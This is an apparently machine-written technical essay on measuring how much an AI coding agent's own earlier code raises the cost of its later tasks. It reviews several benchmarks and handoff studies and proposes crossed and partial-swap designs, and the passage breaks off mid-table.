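Trivedi and Schmitt's six pairs are a narrow sample of code. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, covered 246 repositories, but they used existing code as it was. They collected 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), all written by coding agents. Four agents reviewed each change, and a fifth fixed the problems they reported. The researchers ran this procedure with three models and registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before any run was complete.

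Their measure of quality is CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from signs of poor structure such as long methods and deeply nested conditions. Borg works for CodeScene. For each model, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

log(tokens) ~ CodeHealth + log(lines changed) + language + repository

so that they were comparing changes of similar size. Each additional point of CodeHealth went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model, and all three intervals excluded zero. Between a typical unhealthy pull request, with a score of 2.8, and a typical healthy one, with 9.7, the estimated saving was 22% to 35%. On unhealthy code, the reviewing agents took more turns but didn't write more comments.

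These savings are much larger than the 7.1% from the minimal pairs, but the unhealthy files were also far longer, with a median of 2,146 lines compared with 128 for the healthy files. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues added file length to the regression, the association with CodeHealth shrank for all three models, and every interval then included zero.

They argue that poor structure raises the cost partly through file length. Badly organised code tends to pile up in long files, and their agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so a long file could take more turns. This is plausible, but some files are long for other reasons, such as containing generated code or tables of data. Unhealthy code may also sit in the parts of a program that solve the hardest problems, where any version would take more work to review. The regression compares different changes to different files, so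 it can't separate these explanations or predict how much a team would save by cleaning up a given file.

The handling of runaway runs also affected the results here. For one of the models, 103 pull requests included a review that the system stopped, nearly always because the agent was stuck in a loop. Excluding these pull requests cut the association for that model by about half, and its interval then included zero. But they had lower CodeHealth scores than the rest, so excluding them also removes some of the cost the study was meant to measure. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, as they had preregistered.

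Researchers could separate the effect of file length from that of other aspects of structure by testing agents on the same pull requests with two new versions of each unhealthy file. One version would split the file into shorter ones but leave the functions as they are. The other would untangle the functions but keep the file about as long as before. If the agents used fewer tokens than before on the first version but not on the second, file length would explain the extra token use.

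## Separating inherited cost from harder later tasks

When an agent solves fewer steps late in a sequence, we can compare runs from both starting codebases to work out how much of the drop comes from harder tasks and how much from its early design choices.

Suppose an agent solves step 1 in 80% of runs. At step 5, it succeeds in 60% of runs from the reference implementation and in 35% from its own code. The total fall of 45 points then splits like this:

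35 − 80 = (60 − 80) + (35 − 60) = −20 − 25

The agent would have lost 20 points even with the reference code, because step 5 is harder than step 1. Those 20 points include the effect of a larger codebase, since the reference code has also grown over four steps. The other 25 points are the inherited cost.

Both parts depend on the same 60% success rate for the reference-history runs. If those runs succeed 66% of the time by chance, the difficulty part shrinks to 14 points and the inherited part grows to 31. With 100 runs per rate, each part is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

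The rates being compared must also come from the same sequences. In EvoCode-Bench, all 26 sequences have a fifth round, but only five have a tenth. A difference in average success between rounds 1 and 10 would therefore reflect both the difficulty of the rounds and the change in the set of projects.

### What EvoCode-Bench compares

Shen and colleagues published EvoCode-Bench in May 2026. It has 227 rounds, and they tested 13 agents on it. In one 15-round sequence, the agent builds a command-line tool in Go that processes data files reproducibly. Round 10 changes the format of the tool's manifest, a file that records checksums.

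In a multi-round run, the agent makes this change to the tool it has built itself. In a single-round run, the evaluation software first runs the benchmark authors' scripts for rounds 1 to 9 in order, and the agent then does round 10 in the resulting workspace. Each script makes only its own round's changes, and the authors checked that all the tests still in force passed after each one. The same tests grade both runs and cover the earlier requirements as well as the new one.

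Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% on single rounds and 54.0% on the multi-round measure, which allows four attempts. Twelve of the 13 agents scored higher on single rounds than on the multi-round measure, by 22 to 40 points. Averaged over all agents, the single-round score stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, while the multi-round score fell from 46.7% at round 1 to 21.3% at round 5 and 15.8% at round 8.

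The flat single-round score is good evidence that the later rounds are not much harder. But the multi-round score may have fallen because rounds after an attempt's first failure automatically score zero, not because of the agents' own code.

An agent that solves 80% of rounds, whatever code it starts from, would have a single-round score of 80% throughout. A single attempt would pass all of the first ten rounds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and at least one of four independent attempts would do so 37% of the time. The agent's multi-round score would therefore fall from near 100% to 37% by round 10, which is 43 points below its single-round score, even with no inherited cost.

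Shen and colleagues point out that the multi-round score is ahead at round 1 because of the extra attempts, but behind from round 2 on. They conclude that the effect of the workspace's accumulated state outweighs the benefit of retrying. The imaginary agent shows the same reversal, but later in the sequence.

### Failures that look solvable

Their most direct evidence for inherited cost is that, of 21,234 rounds that agents failed in multi-round runs, the same agents solved 12,111 (57.0%) when they started from the reference. The share was 15.0% at round 1, 59.0% at round 7 and above 80% after round 12.

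Suppose an agent solves every step half the time, whether it starts from its own earlier code or from the reference codebase. Half of the steps it fails from its own code will then be steps it solved from the reference. Someone who looks only at those failures would blame the agent's code for half of them, although the code made no difference.

The solution is to count all four outcomes of a pair, as in the SWE-Maintain table. The table compares this agent with the earlier example, using 100 pairs of runs for each. The cell counts in the second row are invented to match the rates of 60% and 35%.

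| | Both | Reference only | Own code only | Neither | Own-history failures solved from the reference | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code makes no difference | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 |
| Step 5 of the example | 25 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 35 of 65 (54%) | −25 |

The shares of "solvable" failures are almost equal, but the inherited costs are very different. Subtracting the "own code only" count from the "reference only" count reveals the difference, because it cancels out luck on average. In the second row, this leaves a net loss of 35 − 10 = 25 steps. The agent's code may have spoiled more than 25 steps if it also helped on some others.

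The net effect is 25 of 65 failures, or 38%, so calling 54% of the failures inherited would overstate it. In SWE-Maintain, the same correction lowers the share from 22% (346 of 1,605 failures) to 17% (280), using the strict counts given earlier.

Another problem with EvoCode-Bench is that most of its 21,234 failures seem to be rounds that no agent attempted. A run stops at its first real failure, and the remaining rounds are automatically scored zero. The researchers logged 3,657 multi-round execution records, so at least 17,577 of the failed rounds (83%) must be automatic zeros.

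An automatic zero contains almost no information about the round itself, so the share of such rounds that an agent solves from the reference is roughly its ordinary single-round success rate. The share was 55.6% at round 3 and 59.0% at round 7, compared with a single-round score of 52% to 57% over those rounds.

It also explains why the share rises steeply after round 1. Every failure at round 1 is real, which suggests that the round is hard for that agent, and few agents succeed on another try. By round 7, most failures are automatic and are weak evidence of difficulty. The shares above 80% come from only two sequences, whose last rounds may just be easy to do from the reference.

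The 57.0% would probably be similar even if inherited code made later rounds no harder, so it is not evidence that inherited code caused 57% of the failures. A better analysis would compare each agent's success on the rounds it reached with its single-round success on those same rounds. An agent reaches a round only if its code has passed all the tests so far, so this comparison would come close to measuring code debt. It should be possible with the released data, which include the result of every attempt at every round.

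In the published averages, when at least one of an agent's attempts at a sequence had passed round 4, at least one also passed round 5 in 93% of cases. That is far above the single-round average, but the agents that get this far are mostly strong ones working on easier sequences, and they have several attempts. We need their single-round results on the same rounds to know whether their own code slowed them down.

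*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the opposite cell but reports enough to calculate it. Agents did tasks both from clean code and from code that another agent had submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests. The instructions, tests, tools and limits were the same for both starting points. The inherited code was a failed attempt at the same task, not earlier work on a different step, so the losses are not estimates of Δ as defined here.

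On one set of tasks, Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 72.2% when it started from clean code and 20.0% when it started from the failed attempts. Of the tasks it solved from clean code, it failed 75.4% from the failed attempts. These figures imply that it solved about 54% of all tasks only from clean code and 2% only from a failed attempt, so luck explains very little of the loss. Qwen-3.8-Flash failed nearly as many of the tasks it had solved from clean code (63.4%), but it solved about 32% of all tasks only from clean code and 12% only from a failed attempt. Subtracting the 12% from the 32% removes more than a third of its apparent loss.

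### Gaps between isolated and continuous work

Agents score much lower on two other benchmarks when they work on their own code. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Scores exceed 80% when each milestone starts from the reference, but no agent scores above 38.03% when it completes the milestones in sequence, building on its own code. The benchmark's ICML 2026 page still uses its earlier title, *EvoClaw*.

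In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) introduced SWE-STEP (first called SWE-STEPS), which contains chains of 3 to 11 changes from six Python projects. They report that testing each change in isolation overstates success by up to 20 percentage points.

To count as inherited cost, a gap has to come from the starting code alone. The benchmarks compare as follows, with SWE-Maintain included as a reference point:

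| Benchmark | Reported gap | Same tests on both sides | Same conversation history | Comparable scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCode-Bench | 22 to 40 points for most agents | yes | no | no, automatic zeros and four attempts on one side |
| SWE-Milestone | above 80% against at most 38% | yes | no | same formula, but old failures probably count again |
| SWE-STEP | up to 20 points | no, earlier tests added on one side | no | same rule, applied to more tests |
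| SWE-Maintain | 5.6 points on the new task | yes | yes, none on either side | yes |

**SWE-Milestone.** The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision falls with the number of old tests that fail:

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests and breaks nothing, but an earlier mistake has left 62 of the old tests (1%) failing. If those count as broken, precision is 18/80, or 22.5%, and the score is 37%. An agent could therefore do every new task perfectly and still score about as low as the best agent in the study.

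The definition of a broken test doesn't make fully clear whether an old failure counts again at every later milestone. But Deng and colleagues trace failures through the sequence and find that inherited failures and tests that no longer run make up a growing share of the total. The largest drop they mention is also in the project with by far the most old tests, scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

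Recall is a better guide to how well the agents did the new work. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the highest score, had a recall of 55% to 56% on its own code. An average score of 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, even with perfect precision. If Opus 4.6 reached 80% on isolated milestones, its recall was at least 11 points lower on its own code and at most about 45 points lower, and the data don't narrow that range.

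Some of that loss may not come from the code. In the continuous condition, an agent does all of a project's milestones in one session, while in the isolated condition it starts fresh on each one. Memory of earlier milestones can help, and in the first half of the sequence agents often needed fewer turns than on the same milestones in isolation. A long session can also hurt, because the software running the agent has to summarise or delete parts of the conversation.

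The 80% figure also partly reflects how the benchmark was built. Human annotators revised the specifications after trial runs until strong agents typically scored 80% to 90% on isolated milestones. This removes a lot of difficulty unrelated to inheritance. But a specification that is complete for someone starting from the reference code may leave out details that matter when starting from other code. The annotators also replayed whole sequences to look for such omissions.

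Most of the gap in SWE-Milestone is probably inherited cost in the broad sense, and old test failures probably account for a large part of it. The isolated scores do not drop much late in the sequences, so harder tasks can't explain the decline. The benchmark does not show how much of the gap is code debt.

The main comparison in SWE-STEP covers 15 chains with 80 changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66.25% of the changes in isolation and 43.75% in sequence, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. The drop was 7.5 points for GPT 5.2 Chat and averaged about 14 points over five models.

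In the sequential condition, the agent keeps its earlier conversation and must still pass the tests from earlier changes. In the isolated condition, it has neither. Some of the drop could come from the stricter test suite or from the agent's confusion about what it should be doing.

Shastry and colleagues had a language model classify Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in the sequential condition, and it labelled 20 of them "Solving Previous Issues". In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in how the data library pandas reads nested records, but it saw test output left over from an earlier change and reimplemented that change instead. The agent completed 18 fewer changes in sequence than in isolation, so these 20 failures could account for the whole drop, although it might have failed some of them anyway.

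An experiment with another agent system, Aider, supports the same conclusion. The researchers cleared the conversation after each change and gave the agent a list of file paths and function declarations. The table shows the average share of new tests that passed when the agent had this list in all three conditions.

| Model | Isolated | Sequential, conversation kept | Sequential, conversation cleared |
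|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 24.3% | 7.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5% | 21.4% | 37.8% |

Clearing the conversation closed most of the gap, leaving 3.5 points for one model and 0.7 for the other. If these averages are right, the inherited code did very little to worsen the agents' results on the new tests. The averages need checking, though, because the project-by-project figures for the cleared condition are identical to those for a different condition in another table, so at least one of the two tables must contain a copying error.

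### Controls for difficulty

A reference-history run of the same step is the main control for difficulty, but a few additions make the split more trustworthy.

One check is a calibration task, like those in Trivedi and Schmitt's study, in a part of the project that the agent's early code doesn't affect. The agent should succeed equally often from both codebases. If it does worse from its own code, the cause may be a broken build or a difference in the setup. A calibration task late in the sequence can also detect problems that appear after step 1, which a comparison of the identical starts at step 1 can't.

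When some tasks don't depend on each other, researchers can also vary their order. Each task then appears early in some runs and late in others, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison between early and late positions. SWE-Milestone's map of milestone dependencies would make this fairly easy.

A difficulty score helps when there are too few reference-history runs for each step. CodeThread used other models' success rate as the score. If researchers instead call a step easy because the agent under study solved it from the reference, they select steps where that run was lucky. The agent's next run on those steps will tend to do worse from any codebase, and the drop will look like inherited cost. Other models' runs don't share that luck, though different things may be hard for those models.

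Simpler measures of difficulty are less reliable. In SWE-Milestone, scores fell steadily as the reference patch got longer, but they were highest for specifications of medium length, about 500 to 1,500 words. In the first three rounds of EvoCode-Bench, pass rates also varied with the kind of request: agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that added something new, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that overturned an earlier requirement. If requests that overturn earlier requirements are more common late in a sequence, pass rates will fall even when the agent's earlier code is excellent.

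The wording of a task can make it harder when starting from one codebase but not from another. If the instructions call for extending a function that exists only in the developers' version, an agent building on its own code is at a disadvantage, however good that code is. Pan and colleagues therefore checked that later instructions did not depend on details of the developers' earlier patches.

The early code may have already solved the later task, as in 10 of the SWE-Maintain cases. To measure how hard the code is to extend, researchers should remove both runs in the pair, since dropping only one would leave the two sides with different tasks. They should keep the pair when measuring the total effect of the early design on later work, because an agent that builds a general solution at step 1 may deserve credit for making step 5 unnecessary.

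## Separating inherited cost from the limits of the agent

In the step 5 example, the agent failed from both starting codebases in 30 of the 100 pairs. Better early code didn't help in those pairs, so the step may be too hard for this agent. But these failures don't rule out an effect of the early code, because a success rate of zero can't fall further. Similarly, a perfect success rate can hide debt, because the agent may be capable enough to work around bad code.

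### Floors and ceilings

Suppose an agent's early code always halves its odds of solving the next step. The inherited cost in percentage points still varies, because it depends on how likely the agent was to solve the step without that harm. The last column gives the number of runs from each codebase needed for an 80% chance of detecting the inherited cost.

| Solved from the reference | Solved from own code | Δ (points) | Runs per codebase |
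|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | −1.0 | about 2,400 |
| 10% | 5.3% | −4.7 | about 490 |
| 30% | 17.6% | −12.4 | about 180 |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 | about 130 |
| 70% | 53.8% | −16.2 | about 140 |
| 90% | 81.8% | −8.2 | about 280 |
| 98% | 96.1% | −1.9 | about 1,200 |

SWE-Maintain has a clear floor effect. Under the strict score, Agentless with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest loss of the ten combinations of system and model, at 3.1 points, but its success rate fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, or from 8 solved steps to 2. SE-Agent with GPT-5.6-Luna had the largest loss, at 21.0 points, but kept about half of its successes. The small loss for Agentless is therefore not evidence that it was affected less, though eight solved steps are too few to show that it was affected more.

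In *Everything but the Software*, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) had agents build a small Python package feature by feature. They tested whether a clean-up session after each of ten features would raise the final score on hidden tests by at least 10 points more than giving the agent longer sessions. Agents with longer sessions scored only 3.04 points below the maximum, so no clean-up could have reached that target. The clean-up sessions gained 1.19 points. A change request that the agents saw only at the end left much more room for improvement. With Gemini, 8 of 21 runs completed it after clean-up sessions, compared with 16 of 21 after review sessions that changed no code.

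Researchers can also be too quick to blame a floor effect. In CodeThread, GPT-5 did slightly better with its own functions than with the human ones on two benchmarks, and Patel and colleagues suggest that this may be because its lower starting success left less room for a drop. The results don't support that explanation for SWE-Bench Pro, the larger of the two, where GPT-5's lower starting rate makes almost no difference. Working from the human version, GPT-5 solved 39.0% of the issues and MiniMax solved 43.6%. The agent version cut MiniMax's odds of solving an issue by a quarter, which lowered its success rate by 6.9 points. The same cut in odds would have lowered GPT-5's rate by 6.6 points.

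Even when the average solve rate is near 50%, there can still be floor and ceiling effects. An agent that always solves half of the steps and never solves the other half averages 50%, but moderately worse code may not change any of its results. Researchers therefore have to check that each step is of middling difficulty. One way is to run the agent five times on each candidate step from the reference and keep the steps it solves between one and four times. This filter would wrongly drop a step with a true solve rate of 50% only 6% of the time, and would keep a step with a true solve rate of 2% about 10% of the time.

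The pilot should use only the reference. If researchers also required some successes from the agent's own code, they would discard the steps where that code does the most harm. They also need fresh runs for the measurement, because luck in the pilot affected which steps were selected. The resulting Δ will be larger than in ordinary work, which includes many trivial requests and some impossible ones. A study should therefore also report Δ for an unfiltered sample.

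When an agent solves nearly every step, the effort ratio R is the more useful measure, because almost no runs are excluded from it. When the agent solves almost no steps, R is useless, because it requires steps solved from both codebases. Splitting the step into smaller requests or measuring the share of new tests that pass may help in that case.

### Crossing builders with extenders

When a study has each agent extend its own code, switching agents changes both the builder and the extender. On SWE-Bench Pro, GLM lost 13 points when it worked on its own functions, while GPT-5 lost none. GLM may write code that is harder to extend, or it may be worse at extending imperfect code. CodeThread can't distinguish these explanations because neither model worked on the other's functions.

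A crossed design can separate the effect of inherited code from the limits of the agent. Several builders each complete the early steps, and every extender then does the same later step separately from a copy of each builder's code. The reference code counts as the work of one more builder.

In this invented example, a weaker and a stronger agent each build the program 100 times. Each agent then extends all 200 builds once and also does 100 runs from the reference. Each cell shows how many of 100 runs solve the later step.

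| Early code written by | Weaker agent extends | Stronger agent extends |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 30 | 70 |
| Stronger agent | 50 | 76 |
| Reference | 56 | 78 |

The top two rows form the two-by-two table. Averaged over both extenders, the success rate is 50% on the weaker agent's code and 63% on the stronger agent's, so the builder effect is 13 points. Averaged over both builders, the weaker extender solves 40% and the stronger one 73%, so the extender effect is 33 points. The builder effect depends on the extender. Switching to the stronger agent's code raises the weaker extender's success rate by 20 points and the stronger extender's by only 6, so the interaction is 14 points.

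Subtracting the reference row gives the inherited costs. The weaker agent loses 26 points on its own code, but the stronger agent loses only 8 on the same code, which is 18 fewer. On the stronger agent's code, the weaker agent loses 6 points and the stronger agent loses 2. A same-agent study would miss the 18-point difference because it would report only the 26 and the 2, and readers would probably conclude that the weaker agent writes far worse code.

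Part of the interaction is a ceiling effect. The better code raises the weaker extender's success rate by 20 points, which multiplies its odds of success by 2.33. The same factor would raise the stronger extender's rate from 70% to 84.5%, a gain of 14.5 points, but it actually gains 6. Of the 14-point difference between the two extenders' gains, 5.5 points come from the percentage scale and 8.5 from the stronger extender's greater ability to cope with the weaker agent's code.

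Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. With 100 runs per cell, the builder effect is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the interaction by about 18 points either way. Detecting a 14-point interaction reliably would take about 340 runs per cell.

Two agents are also too few to tell whether an agent finds its own style easier to read. That advantage would raise the two cells where builder and extender are the same, pushing the interaction in the opposite direction from the one in the table. The two effects could cancel and leave an interaction of zero. With three or more agents, researchers can check whether the same-agent cells are higher than expected from the other cells.

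To measure code debt alone, a study should compare only projects where every builder's code passes the earlier tests, or first repair any code that fails them.

### Why old measurements expire

The inherited cost of the early code in a saved workspace depends on which agent extends it, even though the code itself is fixed. In the code search program, one agent might try to add Go by patching each place that assumes Python, and miss one. A stronger agent might recognise the problem and rewrite the search loop first. It would then solve the step but use extra tokens on the rewrite, so Δ would shrink and R would rise.

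A stronger extender can also make the measured debt grow. If an old model solved 2% of the steps from the reference, code that halved its odds of success would lower that rate by one percentage point. A newer model that solves 50% would drop almost 17 points if the same code halved its odds too. An old Δ can therefore be too high or too low for today's agents. CodeThread's figures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 measure how those two models performed on their own code.

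Saving the early builds as well as the scores lets researchers have a new model extend the old builds and the reference without repeating the early steps. If the new model will also write the early code, they need new builds as well.

No published study appears to have run the full crossed design on finished early steps. Pan and colleagues say they did not study agents building on another agent's work, but they released all their agents' trajectories, so another team could add the missing cells. For two of their systems, the same-agent and reference cells already exist. Filling the other two cells would take 400 new runs, one per cell for each of the 200 later steps.

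The closest thing to a crossed experiment concerns interrupted tasks. It is part of a study that gives successor agents the same half-finished code but different amounts of information about their predecessor's work.

### Poor code or lost context

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had the model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed check. Not every run reached the last stage, so there were 181 handoff points. At each one, they froze the repository and had a successor finish the task from that state.

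The successor received one of four views of the earlier work: the repository alone, the complete record of the predecessor's actions, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The 2,172 takeover runs covered three successor models and all four views. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (model actions and tool outputs).

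| Successor | Repository only | Full record | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

The files were identical across each row, so these differences can't come from poor code. With the full record, successors needed fewer than half as many events. The effect on success was smaller, and for the two kinds of notes it was statistically clear only for Devstral. The event counts don't include the work of writing the notes.

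Most of Devstral's gain from the summary came from preserving solutions that were already correct. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the code already solved the task. Devstral broke 14 of these solutions when given only the repository, but only one when also given a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the summary. At the 110 points where the task was still unsolved and no existing behaviour was broken, the summary helped it solve only three more.

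In the crossed part of the study, each of the three models also served as predecessor, for a total of 510 handoff points and 6,120 runs. The full record reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings. The detailed figures, which cover Devstral as successor, show that with only the repository it needed a median of 175 events after Qwen, 179 after Gemma and 173 after itself, so its effort was almost the same whichever model had started the task. However, each predecessor produced its own handoff points, and nobody ran the successors from a reference version of the half-finished work.

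More context doesn't always help a model continue another model's work. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The second model always kept the first model's file edits, but the amount it saw of the first model's history varied. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points. The first row gives the result for the second model working alone on the same tasks.

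| What the second model starts from | Opus after Haiku | Sol after Luna | Haiku after Opus | Luna after Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Inherited edits, no history | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Inherited edits, full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |

These rows separate the effect of inherited code from that of inherited context. When Opus took over from Haiku, it lost about 7 points with the edits alone and 3 more with the history, for a total of 10. Sol lost 16 points in total, but only 4 with the edits alone. For both stronger models, the interval for the extra loss from the history excludes zero. The weaker models gained from the stronger models' edits, and gained more when they also had the history.

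When Haiku wrote Opus a summary of its edits, Opus solved 71.8%, no more than without one. Either the edits themselves caused the loss, or Opus lacked the context to understand them and Haiku's summary didn't supply it.

Tasks also cost more when Opus took over with Haiku's full history, averaging $1.61 compared with $0.81 when it saw only the edits. Restarting Opus on the original code without either would have cost $0.90, including Haiku's wasted work, and solved 79.2% of the tasks. If an agent's costs climb during one long session, its accumulated history may be the cause even when its code is fine.

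This warning also applies to finished early code. How much work it takes to extend the same files can depend on the context supplied with them, and the effect of that context differs between the agents doing the extending. Own-history and reference-history runs therefore need matching context.

The sizes of these effects don't apply to finished code. An interrupted task leaves half-made edits and unresolved test failures that a successor badly needs to know about, while finished code should have few of either. The weaker models also gained from inherited edits because part of their task was already done, but that kind of head start doesn't make the code easier to extend for a different task. A successor can also discard an unfinished attempt and start again, which would have helped Opus, but an agent that inherits four finished steps has to keep their features even if it rewrites the code.

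Researchers could test whether missing explanations make finished code harder to extend by running the next step from the agent's code and from the reference, each with and without a short design note. The same writer should prepare both notes without seeing the next task. If the notes remove the gap between the two codebases, the agent's code was workable but poorly explained, and keeping notes takes much less work than refactoring.

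### Developers as extenders

People also extend code they didn't write, and they may struggle with different things than an agent does. *Echoes of AI* is the randomised experiment on this question. In its first phase, developers added a feature to a recipe-search web application of about 2,500 lines of Java. Developers using AI assistants produced 39 valid solutions, and developers working without them produced 37. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions to extend without AI. Forty completed the task on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

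Developers took a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code. CodeHealth after the second phase was nearly the same, at 8.49 for the AI-assisted group and 8.44 for the other. But developers made an already complex method worse in 55% of the AI-assisted solutions and 31% of the others, although they also removed such methods more often from the AI-assisted code.

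The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The plan called for 128 developers in the second phase, but only 75 of the 225 assigned to it submitted a valid solution. The times leave out everyone who gave up, which would hide some of the harm if difficult code made people more likely to quit. Nearly half of the participants across both phases did not finish in one sitting, so their times are mostly their own estimates.

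The experiment also ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common, and none of the first-phase developers left the whole task to an agent. In terms of the crossed design, it compares two kinds of builder, humans with and without an assistant, and has one kind of extender. A repeat with agent-built code would also need harder later tasks. Eighteen comments from participants described the assignments as too simple, and badly structured code is unlikely to slow anyone down on an easy task.

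## Tracing a later cost to a particular early choice

Swapping the whole codebase shows how much an agent's early code adds to the work of a later step, but not which early decision to change. SWE-Maintain's six code properties and the changed error handling in CodeThread are possible causes, but neither study removed one of them and reran the agent.

### Swapping one choice

To find which early choice added the later work, researchers can use partial swaps, which replace one choice at a time. In the code search program, for example, two shortcuts tied the file scanner (choice A) and the pattern matcher (choice B) to Python. Before the step that adds Go, researchers make one copy of the workspace with a language-neutral scanner and another with a language-neutral matcher. The agent then does the step many times from each copy and from the original.

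Every copy has to be a working program. If the new scanner returns file records and the agent's matcher takes file names, the copy needs an adapter between them. The adapter is extra code for the extender to read, so the original should get a similar one. As in CodeThread, each copy should pass the same earlier tests as the original and still fail the new step's tests. No hidden test should call the scanner or the matcher directly.

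Some choices are spread across several modules. In the bank-statement example, the agent referred to columns by position throughout the program, so replacing one file would not remove the choice. Someone has to rewrite all the affected code without knowing what the next step will be. That person may also improve names and comments, which could help the extender. As a control, the same person can write a second copy that is just as tidy but still uses column positions. Any difference in the work needed to extend the two copies then comes from the choice.

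### When two choices share the loss

Suppose the runs of the Go step give these success rates:

| | B kept | B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **A kept** | 30% | 40% |
| **A replaced** | 45% | 70% |

Replacing choices A and B together gains 40 points. Replacing only A gains 15 and replacing only B gains 10, so testing them one at a time accounts for just 25 of the 40. Starting with both replaced and restoring one at a time overestimates the total, because restoring A loses 30 points and restoring B loses 25, which adds up to 55.

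One sum is 15 points too low and the other 15 points too high because the two shortcuts interact, as either one alone is often enough to make the step fail. Measuring success in percentage points explains almost none of this interaction. If each replacement multiplied the odds of success by the same factor whether or not the other had been made, replacing both would raise the success rate to only 56%.

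One way to divide the 40 points is to average over the two orders in which someone could make the replacements:

A's share = ((45 − 30) + (70 − 40)) / 2 = 22.5 points

B's share = ((40 − 30) + (70 − 45)) / 2 = 17.5 points

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this average, now called the Shapley value, in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The shares always add up to the total, and with two choices each gets half of the interaction. The shares are a poor guide to repairs, because a team that rewrites only the scanner would gain 15 points, not its share of 22.5.

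With 100 runs per version, each share is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Ranking the choices is even harder, because the gap between their shares is only 5 points here, the same as the gap between the two single replacements. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 1,500 runs of each replacement.

The number of versions also doubles with each added choice, so ten choices would need 1,024. Researchers can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. If one replacement doesn't work without another, it is simplest to treat the two as one choice.

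### Searching among many suspects

Delta debugging is an established way to search a large set of changes for the few that cause a failure. Zeller (1999) introduced it in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, using an example from the debugger GDB. A new release of GDB had changed 178,000 lines, and a graphical front end no longer worked with it. Zeller's tool broke the difference into 8,721 changes and looked for the ones responsible.

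The basic algorithm splits the changes into two halves, applies each half to the old version and runs the failing test. If the test fails with one half, the algorithm searches that half further. If the test passes with each half alone, the failure depends on changes from both, so the algorithm searches each half while keeping the other applied. Many combinations of changes don't build or run. The extended algorithm counts these as unresolved and tries smaller groups.

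After 470 tests, the tool had traced the failure to a single changed line. GDB now described a setting as an "Argument list" instead of "Arguments", and the front end could not parse the new wording. Most of the first 457 tests were unresolved. Grouping changes by directory, file and shared identifiers cut the total to 289 tests. Cleve and Zeller (2000) reduced it to 97 in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* by also grouping changes by function.

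A later version of the algorithm, described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002), guarantees a 1-minimal result, meaning that removing any single change from it makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing set may still exist, because removing two or more changes at once could leave the failure in place. Testing every smaller set would take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the size of the result.

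To apply the method here, one would use the reference code as the old version, the agent's design choices as the changes, and the later step as the test. No published study appears to have done this. Grouping the differences between the agent's code and the reference code by design choice would matter, because a random mixture of the two will rarely compile.

The larger obstacle is that an agent's success is partly luck. If the agent solves the step 70% of the time from good code and 30% from bad, a single run misjudges the code 30% of the time. A search that needs ten such tests would get them all right only 3% of the time. Using the majority result of 21 runs for each test raises the chance of getting one test right to about 97%, and all ten to about 77%. At $1.51 a run, the mean cost of a GPT 5.5 checkpoint in SlopCodeBench, those 210 runs would cost about $320.

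*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses the same problem in simulated elevators and robots, where an input can fail in one run and pass in the next. It replaces the single test with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. Faster versions of the method try reductions speculatively, repeat the runs only when necessary and go back a step if the check fails. These shortcuts would also suit coding agents, whose runs are similarly slow and expensive.

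Repeated runs don't remove the need for a yes-or-no answer, though. Researchers have to decide what success rate counts as working, and in the Go example the result depends on that decision:

| Success rate that counts as working | What the search would blame |
|---|---|
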